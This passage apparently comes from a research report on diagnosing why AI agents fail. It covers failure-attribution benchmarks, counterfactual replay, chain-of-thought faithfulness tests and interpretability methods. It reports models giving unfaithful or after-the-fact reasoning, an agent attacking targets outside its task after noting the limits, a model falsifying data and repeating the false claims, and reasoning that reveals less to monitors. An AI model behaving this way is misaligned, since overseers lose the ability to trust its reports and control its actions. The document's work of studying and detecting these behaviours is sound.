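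Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor in which researchers planted errors in a controlled way. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs, and ReCast reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. But planted errors seem to be much easier to find. GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once, found 69.7% of them, compared with 17.9% of the decisive steps in Who&When. Real failures often involve several small errors, none of which looks out of place.

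The logs also limit these scores. Shah and Kathrotia point out that Who&When and TRAIL leave out what happens inside the harness, such as which instructions it dropped when it shortened the model's input. In their test of log schemas, a log of tool calls led to the right step in only 16.7% of the faulty runs, and OpenTelemetry-style spans in 10.8%. Their own, more detailed schema led to the right step far more often.

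### How far people agree on the cause

A method's score also depends on the labels, which experts don't always agree on. The three experts who labeled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first annotations. They discussed these until they agreed, so the final labels don't show this uncertainty.

In a study by Luan and colleagues, three annotators independently examined 536 failed runs on web tasks and marked the earliest step at which someone could have acted on an error that led to the failure. Before any discussion, all three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs, and at least two did in 95.9%. These figures imply that two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average.

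The annotators agreed less on what had gone wrong. They could assign a step more than one of four kinds of error, such as violating a constraint of the task or repeating an action that had already failed. All three gave the same full description, including the step, in only 39% of runs. A fourth annotator then reviewed each case, and in 100 of the 536 cases the final description matched none of the first three.

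Some answers scored as wrong in these benchmarks may therefore be defensible. If the office agent opened an unnecessary file and later copied from it, one expert might blame the opening and another the copying, even though they agree on every fact in the log. A perfect score would show that a method reproduces the experts' convention for choosing among such steps.

### Changing a step and running on

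Instead of judging what a correction would have changed, researchers can make the change and see what happens. *Causal Agent Replay*, published in June 2026, sets out a method for this. It requires restoring the run's exact state before a given step, with all the difficulties that involves for an agent that acts on outside systems. For each step k, the procedure is:

1. Keep all the steps before k as they were.
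2. Have the same model choose step k again.
3. Let the agent continue live to the end.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the share of failures with the original outcome.

Suppose the company does this for the five steps of the office agent's run, with 100 continuations each:

| Step chosen again | Continuations that disclose private data |
|---|---|
| 1. Check the calendar | 41 |
| 2. Open the customer's file | 38 |
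| 3. Plan the email and decide to quote account details | 40 |
| 4. Write the email | 100 |
| 5. Send it | 100 |

The original run ended in a disclosure, so the failure rate starts at 100%. A new choice at step 3 lowers it to 40% (95% confidence interval about 31% to 50%). A new choice at step 4 leaves it at 100%, because quoting the details is already part of the plan. The step that contains the harmful text is therefore a poor place to look for the decision that led to it.

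Checking the calendar also appears to have a large effect, although it has nothing to do with the disclosure. This is because redoing that step makes the agent redo every later choice, including the plan at step 3. *Causal Agent Replay* deals with this through what it calls the point of commitment, the latest step at which a new choice still makes a detectable difference (step 3 in this example).

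### The choice of substitute

The size of the effect depends on what replaces the original step. The company could also dictate a new plan at step 3 instead of letting the model choose one:

| Replacement for the plan | Disclosures in 100 continuations | Apparent effect of the step |
|---|---|---|
| A new choice by the same model | 40 | 60 points |
| "Reply without quoting the file" | 2 | 98 points |
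| "Summarize the customer's billing history" | 85 | 15 points |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Letting the same model choose again shows how much the failure depended on chance at that point. Dictating a plan shows what that particular correction would have achieved. Who&When's definition assumes both a correct action and suitable steps after it, although a real agent might repeat the mistake two steps later.

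Letting the model choose again at a step cannot identify the cause of a failure that the model repeats every time. If the model always decides to quote account details, a new choice at step 3 or any other step never prevents the disclosure. The method then finds no cause, even though a better plan would have worked. It is therefore best suited to occasional failures, and an agent that consistently misreads a rule has to be tested with dictated corrections.

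### When several steps are causes

Many failures require more than one mistake. Suppose the email does harm only because the agent first adds an outsider to the recipients and later quotes account details. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the harm. Under Who&When's rule, the cause is the earlier mistake because it is the first decisive error, but the point of commitment is the later one because a new choice there can still prevent the harm. Two careful investigators could therefore name different steps from the same evidence.

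Blame can also be divided. Suppose the agent repeats each mistake 30% of the time when it chooses again, independently of the other:

| Choices kept from the original run | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| Only the recipients | 30% |
| Only the account details | 30% |
| Neither | 9% |

Each mistake raises the failure rate by 70 points, from 30% to 100%, when the other is already in place. Adding the two increases gives 140 points, but together the mistakes raise the rate by only 91, from 9% to 100%. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages what each mistake adds with and without the other in place. Here each mistake adds 70 points with the other and 21 points (from 9% to 30%) without it, so each gets a share of 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to 91.

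*Causal Agent Replay* tested its software on an artificial model with this structure, where the right answer is known. The software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two real causes and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

This confirms that the calculation works, but the artificial models are far simpler than a language model, and the published demonstrations use simulated tools. The method also takes a lot of computation. Running 100 continuations from every step of a 300-step run would take 30,000 partial runs, and dividing blame among combinations of steps takes many more. An investigator would probably use one of the trace-reading methods to pick a few likely steps, then test only those.

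### Whether a targeted repair beats running again

Acting on a good diagnosis should fix more failures than retrying without one. Luan and colleagues tested this on their 536 failed runs, which came from three multi-agent frameworks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero.

The targeted repair uses fixed rules and a judge model to check each step as the agents complete it. When a step looks suspicious enough, the system pauses, rebuilds the run up to that point, adds an instruction suited to the problem and continues live. For example, if the agents keep repeating a failed search, the system tells them to take an action that makes progress. This method had one attempt per failure, while the complete reruns had up to three.

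| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted repair at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |
| Complete rerun, no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Complete rerun after the agents reflect on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Complete rerun with advice from a critic model | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Restart from a random step, no diagnosis | 1 | 3.7% |
| Restart from the last step, no diagnosis | 1 | 1.3% |

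The targeted repair fixed almost three times as many failures as plain reruns, and it came first in all three frameworks. Both kinds of rerun guided by general advice did slightly worse than plain reruns, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The experiment doesn't show why the targeted repair worked. The repair combined a well-chosen step with a specific instruction, while the restarts from random and last steps had neither. The same instruction might also have helped at a random step. An instruction can also compensate for an error without identifying it. For example, a reminder to leave out account details can lead to an acceptable email even when the real problem was an unnecessary file. Four out of five failures remained after the repair, and the experiment tested only one model.

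The results show more clearly that a successful rerun is weak evidence. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 originally successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. With this much variation, a failed run can succeed when rerun with nothing fixed. In one case, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the web pages they extracted didn't contain the data. In a plain rerun, they still gave the accepted answer of 30%, and the checker counted this as a repair even though they said they had relied on general historical patterns.

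Diagnoses can be useful even when many of them miss the exact step. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's analyses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns past runs into written guidance for an agent. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own failure analysis. A developer improving an agent can tolerate some wrong diagnoses, but an auditor assigning responsibility for one email can't.

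### Why the model chose that step

A cause of this kind explains how a run unfolded. If a new choice at step 3 lowers the disclosure rate from 100% to 40%, the company has good reason to believe the plan led to the disclosure. It then knows where to add a check, but not why the model chose that plan.

The company can narrow this down by changing the model's input instead of its action. *Causal Agent Replay* includes operations that edit a tool result or the earlier conversation before the agent continues. Suppose the instructions tell the agent to answer "as fully as possible". If the company deletes that phrase, has the model plan the email again 100 times, and sees 10 disclosures instead of 40, the phrase contributed to the failure. The trace doesn't show why the model gave the phrase more weight than the instruction not to quote account details, because it doesn't record the model's internal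 processes.

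## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

A trace that includes the chain of thought may still seem to contain the model's reasons. Just before the office agent drafts its email, it might write that the recipient needs the account balance to settle a billing question. If that is why it quoted the balance, the company has its explanation. Researchers test such statements by adding an influence they control and checking whether the model includes it in its stated reasons.

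### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the basic test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B for the new question, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2025). The models' written reasoning contained arguments for B on its merits and never mentioned the pattern.

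Anthropic applied the test to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). The four models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason at length before answering. The questions came from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, a harder set of science questions. Each model answered with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a later replication from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists the six hints:

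- The user suggests the option.
- An earlier message, written as if by the model, gives it as the answer.
- A small square marks the right option in ten worked examples, and this option in the real question.
- Data attached to the question list it as the answer.
- A piece of grading code accepts only this option.
- A message claims that the model has gained unauthorized access to the answer.

According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hint, although the hint had affected its answer.

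### How researchers compute the rate

These percentages cover only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, and each hint points to an option it didn't choose the first time.

1. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions.
2. On another 40, it switches to one of the two remaining options. The hint doesn't point there, so these switches are probably random.
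3. If random switches are spread evenly, about 20 fall on each option. About 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option would then have happened anyway, which leaves 180 due to the hint.
4. In 45 of the 200 cases, the reasoning mentions the hint and relies on it. The raw rate is 45/200, or 22.5%. The corrected rate is 45/180, or 25%.

The correction for random switches fails when the hint is right. These switches aren't spread evenly across the answers, because a model that missed a question may well get it right on a second try. The Redwood replication ran each missed question five times without a hint and dropped any that the model answered correctly at least once, about 41% of them. For almost every model, this raised the share of correct hints that were acknowledged in the reasoning.

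The rate also leaves out every case where the answer stayed the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and many didn't mention the cue there either. Leaving out the cue may be harmless if it had no effect. But a hint can also strengthen a decision the model was already going to make, and the usual rate would miss this.

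A model can have a low disclosure rate even when undisclosed influence is rare, because it may seldom follow cues. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the share of all cases in which the model follows a cue without stating its decision to do so. If F is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the result is F × (1 − V). A model that follows half of all cues and discloses 60% of those decisions has an undisclosed rate of 20%. One that follows a tenth of cues and discloses only 20% of those decisions has an undisclosed rate of 8%, even though its disclosure rate is lower.

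Finally, researchers usually have another model judge whether a passage acknowledges the hint. The Redwood replication had two Claude models judge the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. The older judge, Claude 3 Opus, found much less acknowledgment than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its result was close to Anthropic's published figure of 39%. DeepSeek-R1 also followed wrong hints far less often than in the original study, for reasons the replication did not establish. That published figure is therefore quite uncertain.

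### Changing the reasoning itself

A hint test can reveal that a model omitted a reason, but it doesn't show whether the reasons the model gave affected its answer. To find out, researchers alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model working out the square root of 144 still answers 12 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12".

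If removing a line of the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the line may have played no part, or the model may have used it at first and reached the same answer another way once it was gone. Altered reasoning can also be unlike anything in the model's training data, so a changed answer may be a response to the unfamiliar text.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers change one intermediate value in a problem and use a program to calculate what the new answer should be. As a control, they also make a placebo edit, which changes the wording but not the meaning and so should not change the answer. They score every run, because counting only those with correct answers would give an unrepresentative sample.

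*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a similar test for agents. The test replaces one step of the agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue from there. An investigator would need to run many continuations, as when testing which step caused a failure.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined mathematical solutions for clearly illogical steps that the model didn't acknowledge as illogical. Human reviewers confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode, 5 of 114 in its reasoning mode, and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1. Asking the model to check its own work helped little, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode flagged all 13 faulty solutions but also 40 others.

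### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's decision. They require a faithful explanation to be sound, to affect the conclusion, and to include all the relevant causes. In the hint tests, the models' explanations failed the last requirement. They also argue that the problem may lie in how models work, because a model processes information along many paths at once and a text can present only one line of argument. They reviewed 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 244 treated the text as a way to interpret the model.

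Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Many of the chains that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models.

How much an omission matters depends on who is reading the explanation. Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant who lacks a required license, but a recruiter's note calling her "too old" also influenced the decision. Reasoning that mentions only the license is accurate but incomplete. A developer might still find it useful, but it leaves out the reason that matters most to the applicant.

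In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model has little need to write down something simple, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A, but if it can't do a task without intermediate steps, those steps should appear in the text.

METR tested this by adding clues that gave away the answers to mathematics problems the models had failed ten times out of ten. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. In one, the answer was the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR first measured whether each model could decode a clue without writing anything, then let it reason freely.

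METR examined 21,272 runs by Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B on clues that required written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard was more lenient than Anthropic's, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. Under the stricter standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that shows the steps it really used but falsely claims to have seen the calculation in a dream.

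METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning and decide whether a clue had been available. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on simple clues that the model hadn't acknowledged, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a proper solution. An email that quotes an account balance wouldn't look suspicious in this way, even if its stated reasons were incomplete.

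The models also used clues more often in this experiment than they normally would. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt to make the models use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they mostly concern different cases:

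| Influence on the decision | Example | What to expect in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough to use without written steps | A user's opinion, or a recruiter's remark about age | The model often leaves it out |
| Requires written steps | A clue that the model has to calculate | The steps almost always appear, but the model may misstate where they came from |
| One of several routes to the same answer | A memorized result that the model could also calculate | The text may describe only one route |

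The decision to quote the balance probably belongs in the first row. The phrase "as fully as possible" in the agent's instructions could lead the agent to quote the balance without any calculation, so METR's result gives little assurance that the phrase would appear in the reasoning.

### Results for current models

All 30 models in the Redwood replication, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed wrong hints to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed the user's opinion, but it followed the small square on 24% of the questions where the square marked a wrong option. These results conflict with some of Anthropic's documentation for recent models, which describes the hint test as unworkable because the models no longer follow hints.

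All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Removing questions that a model could answer by itself reduced the median difference to 19 points. An improper influence may therefore be hardest to find when it leads to a decision that looks reasonable. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the researcher who supervised it was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

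*LLM CoTs remain monitorable* measured how often a model followed a simple hint without disclosing it, then subtracted how often the model gave the same answer without a hint. The result varied widely between models; it was 3 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, models gave the hinted answer about as often as they did with no hint.

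### Influences that arrive through a tool

In most of these tests, the hint is in the user's message. But agents get much of their information from tools, and Gema and colleagues found that models disclose a hint's influence less often when it comes from a tool.

In one scenario used by Gema and colleagues, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model also receives information about the user's political views, either in the user's message or as the same text returned by a tool. The information can be a direct summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without this information.

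All 15 open models were less likely to state that they had decided to tailor the answer when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Both conditions apply to an office agent that opens a customer's emails.

Instructing the models to name their sources didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in disclosure between user messages and tool results for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, the main reason was that they became worse at disclosing influences from user messages.

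Logging the reasoning also added little in this test. GPT-5.6 Luna read transcripts and scored how far each answer had followed the user's preference. In 71% to 73% of cases, it scored an answer that had followed the preference higher than one that hadn't, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the reasoning to the rest of the transcript raised this by one to two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, but brought no detectable improvement when the preference came from a tool.

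The choice of measure affects these results. The open gpt-oss model had one of the lowest rates of undisclosed hints in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, but did poorly in the study by Gema and colleagues. They looked for a stated decision to follow the preference, not just a passing mention of it.

### Reasons for choosing a tool call

Gema and colleagues themselves wrote the tool calls into the transcripts, so their experiment doesn't test why an agent chooses a particular call. There is less evidence on that question.

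*Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that the text an agent writes before using a tool doesn't determine the exact call. For example, the office agent might write that it needs the customer's contact details. It could then request only those details or the whole file, and the reasoning would fit either request equally well.

Agents can also write down a good reason not to act and then act anyway. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes how to find such cases by searching the reasoning for explicit mentions of a risk before a forbidden tool call. The UK's AI Security Institute observed this behavior in GPT-6 Astra during simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a subset of runs chosen as likely to go wrong, the model considered the limits of its task every time but often went on to attack targets outside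 them. An auditor who found the rule in the office agent's reasoning couldn't conclude that the agent had followed it.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a second model was less able to infer from Astra's reasoning what Astra had done. The overview attributes this finding largely to tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, but the system card also reports a decline in ordinary tests.

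In the ordinary tests, Astra performed a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol then answered a question about it, such as whether an added hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI compared Sol's responses with known results. Astra scored lower than its predecessor for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at length.

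In two of the tests, Astra was still harder to monitor than its predecessor, even when it wrote as much. One test used health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion, and the other involved destructive actions. The added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of it. However, on the health questions and one other test, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

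Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the case for relying on METR's 2025 result, which covers only tasks that require written steps, because fewer decisions will require them as models do more without them. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra's design than about other companies extending it until their models' reasoning becomes unreadable.

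### What a log of each text is evidence of

A company can log only the reasoning that its provider returns, which for Codex and Claude Haiku 5.5 is at most a readable summary. The Redwood replication found the same for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and all 14 closed GPT and Gemini models it tested. Companies that run open models such as DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6 can log the full text.

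Providers can read the raw reasoning, and OpenAI does so when monitoring Astra. Outside testers need the provider's permission. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's visible reasoning for two days. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's instead.

| Text in the log | What it is evidence of | What it can't establish |
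|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | That nothing else influenced the action |
| Summary of the reasoning | What the raw reasoning probably covered | That a missing factor was also missing from the raw reasoning |
| Reasons in the visible answer | What the agent told the user | What it wrote in its reasoning but left out of the answer |
| Justification on request | What the model says when someone asks | That it used this reason when it acted |

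Omissions are hard to interpret in a summary of a model's reasoning. In the Redwood replication, the GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, but the replication had access only to summaries. The models may not have written about the hints, or the summaries may have left out any mention of them.

Models leave much more out of their visible answers than out of their raw reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32.3%. A log of the reasoning would have contained an acknowledgment in about 88% of cases, and a log of the answers in about 33%. The 88% is far above the rates in Anthropic's study, which is another reason not to apply one figure to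 all models.

A justification requested after an action is the weakest evidence, because it can't have contributed to the action. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. Evidence from inside the network showed that it had partly used a shortcut it didn't mention. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra occasionally falsified data and sometimes repeated the false claims when testers asked follow-up questions.

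One of the hints in Anthropic's study resembles a company questioning its agent. The researchers insert an answer that the model never gave, present it as the model's own, and ask the model to explain its reasoning. In the Redwood replication, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the inserted answer, it almost never acknowledged that answer as a reason, so it can evidently produce an argument for a choice it didn't make.

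An investigator can still test a justification that the agent gives afterward. If the office agent says it quoted the balance to settle a billing question, the company can delete that question from the input, as it could the phrase "as fully as possible", and repeat the planning step. If the agent discloses private data just as often without it, the billing question probably wasn't the reason.

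## Studies of internal activity: how much of a decision can be traced

An investigator who doubts the office agent's stated reasons could look inside the model for the real ones. A language model produces each token by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Whatever led the model to quote the account balance must have acted through those numbers.

A model's activations are easier to recompute than to interpret. If the company runs an open model and has kept the complete input and the conditions on Cankaya's list, it can recompute every activation exactly. But the activations have no labels, and a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. A neuron's value when the model wrote the balance therefore doesn't show whether the model was responding to the billing question or to the phrase "as fully as possible".

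The rerun is still useful for experiments because an investigator can change one internal value, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. The methods in this section largely work this way.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that led to one output token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they build one at Anthropic:

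1. **Train a readable replacement.** A language model has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using units called features. The training penalizes active features, so only a few are active at a time, and many of them respond to one recognizable concept, such as Texas.
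2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns. Wherever the replacement's output is wrong, they add a correction, called an error node.
3. **Calculate the contributions.** With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes. Feature s contributes a × w to feature t, where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection. If "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 2.
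4. **Remove the minor parts.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Dropping those with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the features and costs about 20% of the behavior explained.
5. **Label the rest by hand.** People read texts that activate each feature, give it a name, and group features that play the same role.
6. **Test the account in the original model.** The researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

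The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the original.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, or memorized a similar sentence.

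In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated a group of features that promote naming a capital. Both paths led to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The researchers then changed the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, since a memorized sentence about Dallas would not produce the capital of California.

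In another case, closer to the email example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had divided the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. The written solution looked like a calculation leading to 4, although the model had worked backward from 4.

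Lindsey and colleagues couldn't explain why the model relied on the user's answer in the first place. The company has a similar question about why the office agent followed "as fully as possible" instead of the instruction not to quote account details.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this figure is hard to quantify, and it depends on their own judgment of what is satisfying. They also say that even in the successful cases, the account captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

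Part of the problem is that the replacement model only approximates the original. With 30 million features, it reproduced the MLP outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a normalized error of 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, the error was 11.5%. Without corrections, the smaller model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

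The corrections make the numbers match without explaining them. In one example, the model refused a request for password-stealing software that a user had disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, which represent these corrections, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Copying the attention patterns creates another gap. The model correctly answered B to a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, where option B was 1945. The graph linked that answer to a feature active on option B but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step took place in attention. An agent constantly has to pick out the relevant part of a long input, so this gap could affect many of its decisions.

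The graphs also omit inactive features by default. If the office agent disclosed the balance because something suppressed a feature that normally makes it cautious about private data, the graph wouldn't include that feature unless an investigator thought to add it.

With its corrections, the replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on the chosen prompt, but it may compute them differently, so the match doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Similarly, the functions x² and 2x both give 4 when x is 2, and only changing x reveals that they differ. When x is 3, they give 9 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same internal changes in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The discrepancies grew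 substantially over later layers.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a newer method to look for concepts that are active inside a model and that it could put into words, even if it never does. The method doesn't try to trace every step. Anthropic announced the work in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*.

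Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activity at one layer affects the model's final layer, at the current token and at later ones. For layer ℓ, it computes the average

Jℓ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

where h is the model's activity at a given layer and position, and t′ is the same position as t or a later one. The average covers 1,000 varied prompts, so it reflects what the activity generally disposes the model to write, not its effect in one particular text. Multiplying the current activity by Jℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

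For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout at intermediate layers included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the internal directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

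The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also exchanged the answers at different depths in the model. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

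A concept can appear in the readout without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and set four kinds of task. The name of the language appeared in the readout at similar rates in all four. After they swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. If "private" appeared in the readout as the office agent wrote its email, an investigator couldn't assume that the concept had influenced the wording.

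The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and the concepts it can read account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. A routine action may not depend on these concepts at all, as the Spanish continuation shows.

### Whether models can report their own internal states

Gurnee and colleagues used the same tool to test whether a model's reports about itself reflect its internal activity. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was prominent in the readout. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

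As a control, they built a representation of each concept without the lens and split it into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part was much smaller but affected the model's answers much more, both in this test and in questions like the one about the spider.

| What the researchers exchanged | Unstated step in a question: answer changed to match | Item the model had chosen: new item among its five likeliest answers |
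|---|---|---|
| The lens direction itself | 60% | 88% |
| The readable part of the concept | 61% | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 28% | 5% |
| The rest, with the readable part held at its original value | 6% | 0% |

In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. While the model read the question, they added the direction for a concept, such as "lightning", to its activations. In a version with 100 concepts, the model reported the right one in most trials and didn't mention it elsewhere in its reply.

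They also looked for the parts of the model that carry this information from the question to the reply. Turning off the 1% of attention components most specialized in relaying readable concepts reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Turning off the same number of randomly chosen components didn't reduce it.

These reports can still be wrong about where a thought came from. In one test, the researchers implanted nothing but started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an implanted thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". "Elephant" had been active while the model read the question, so the report matched the model's activity even though the claim of an implanted thought was false.

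Naming an active concept is also much easier than explaining a decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described the school method, but the model had used parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. The account is still incomplete, because suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92 by the same logic, but the model answered 91.

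Training a model to state its principles can also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the newly active concepts, such as "honest", largely reversed the improvement. If a developer trains a model to give better reasons after an incident, the model may no longer act as it did at the time, so its new answers are weak evidence about the old decision.

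### Readouts from agents

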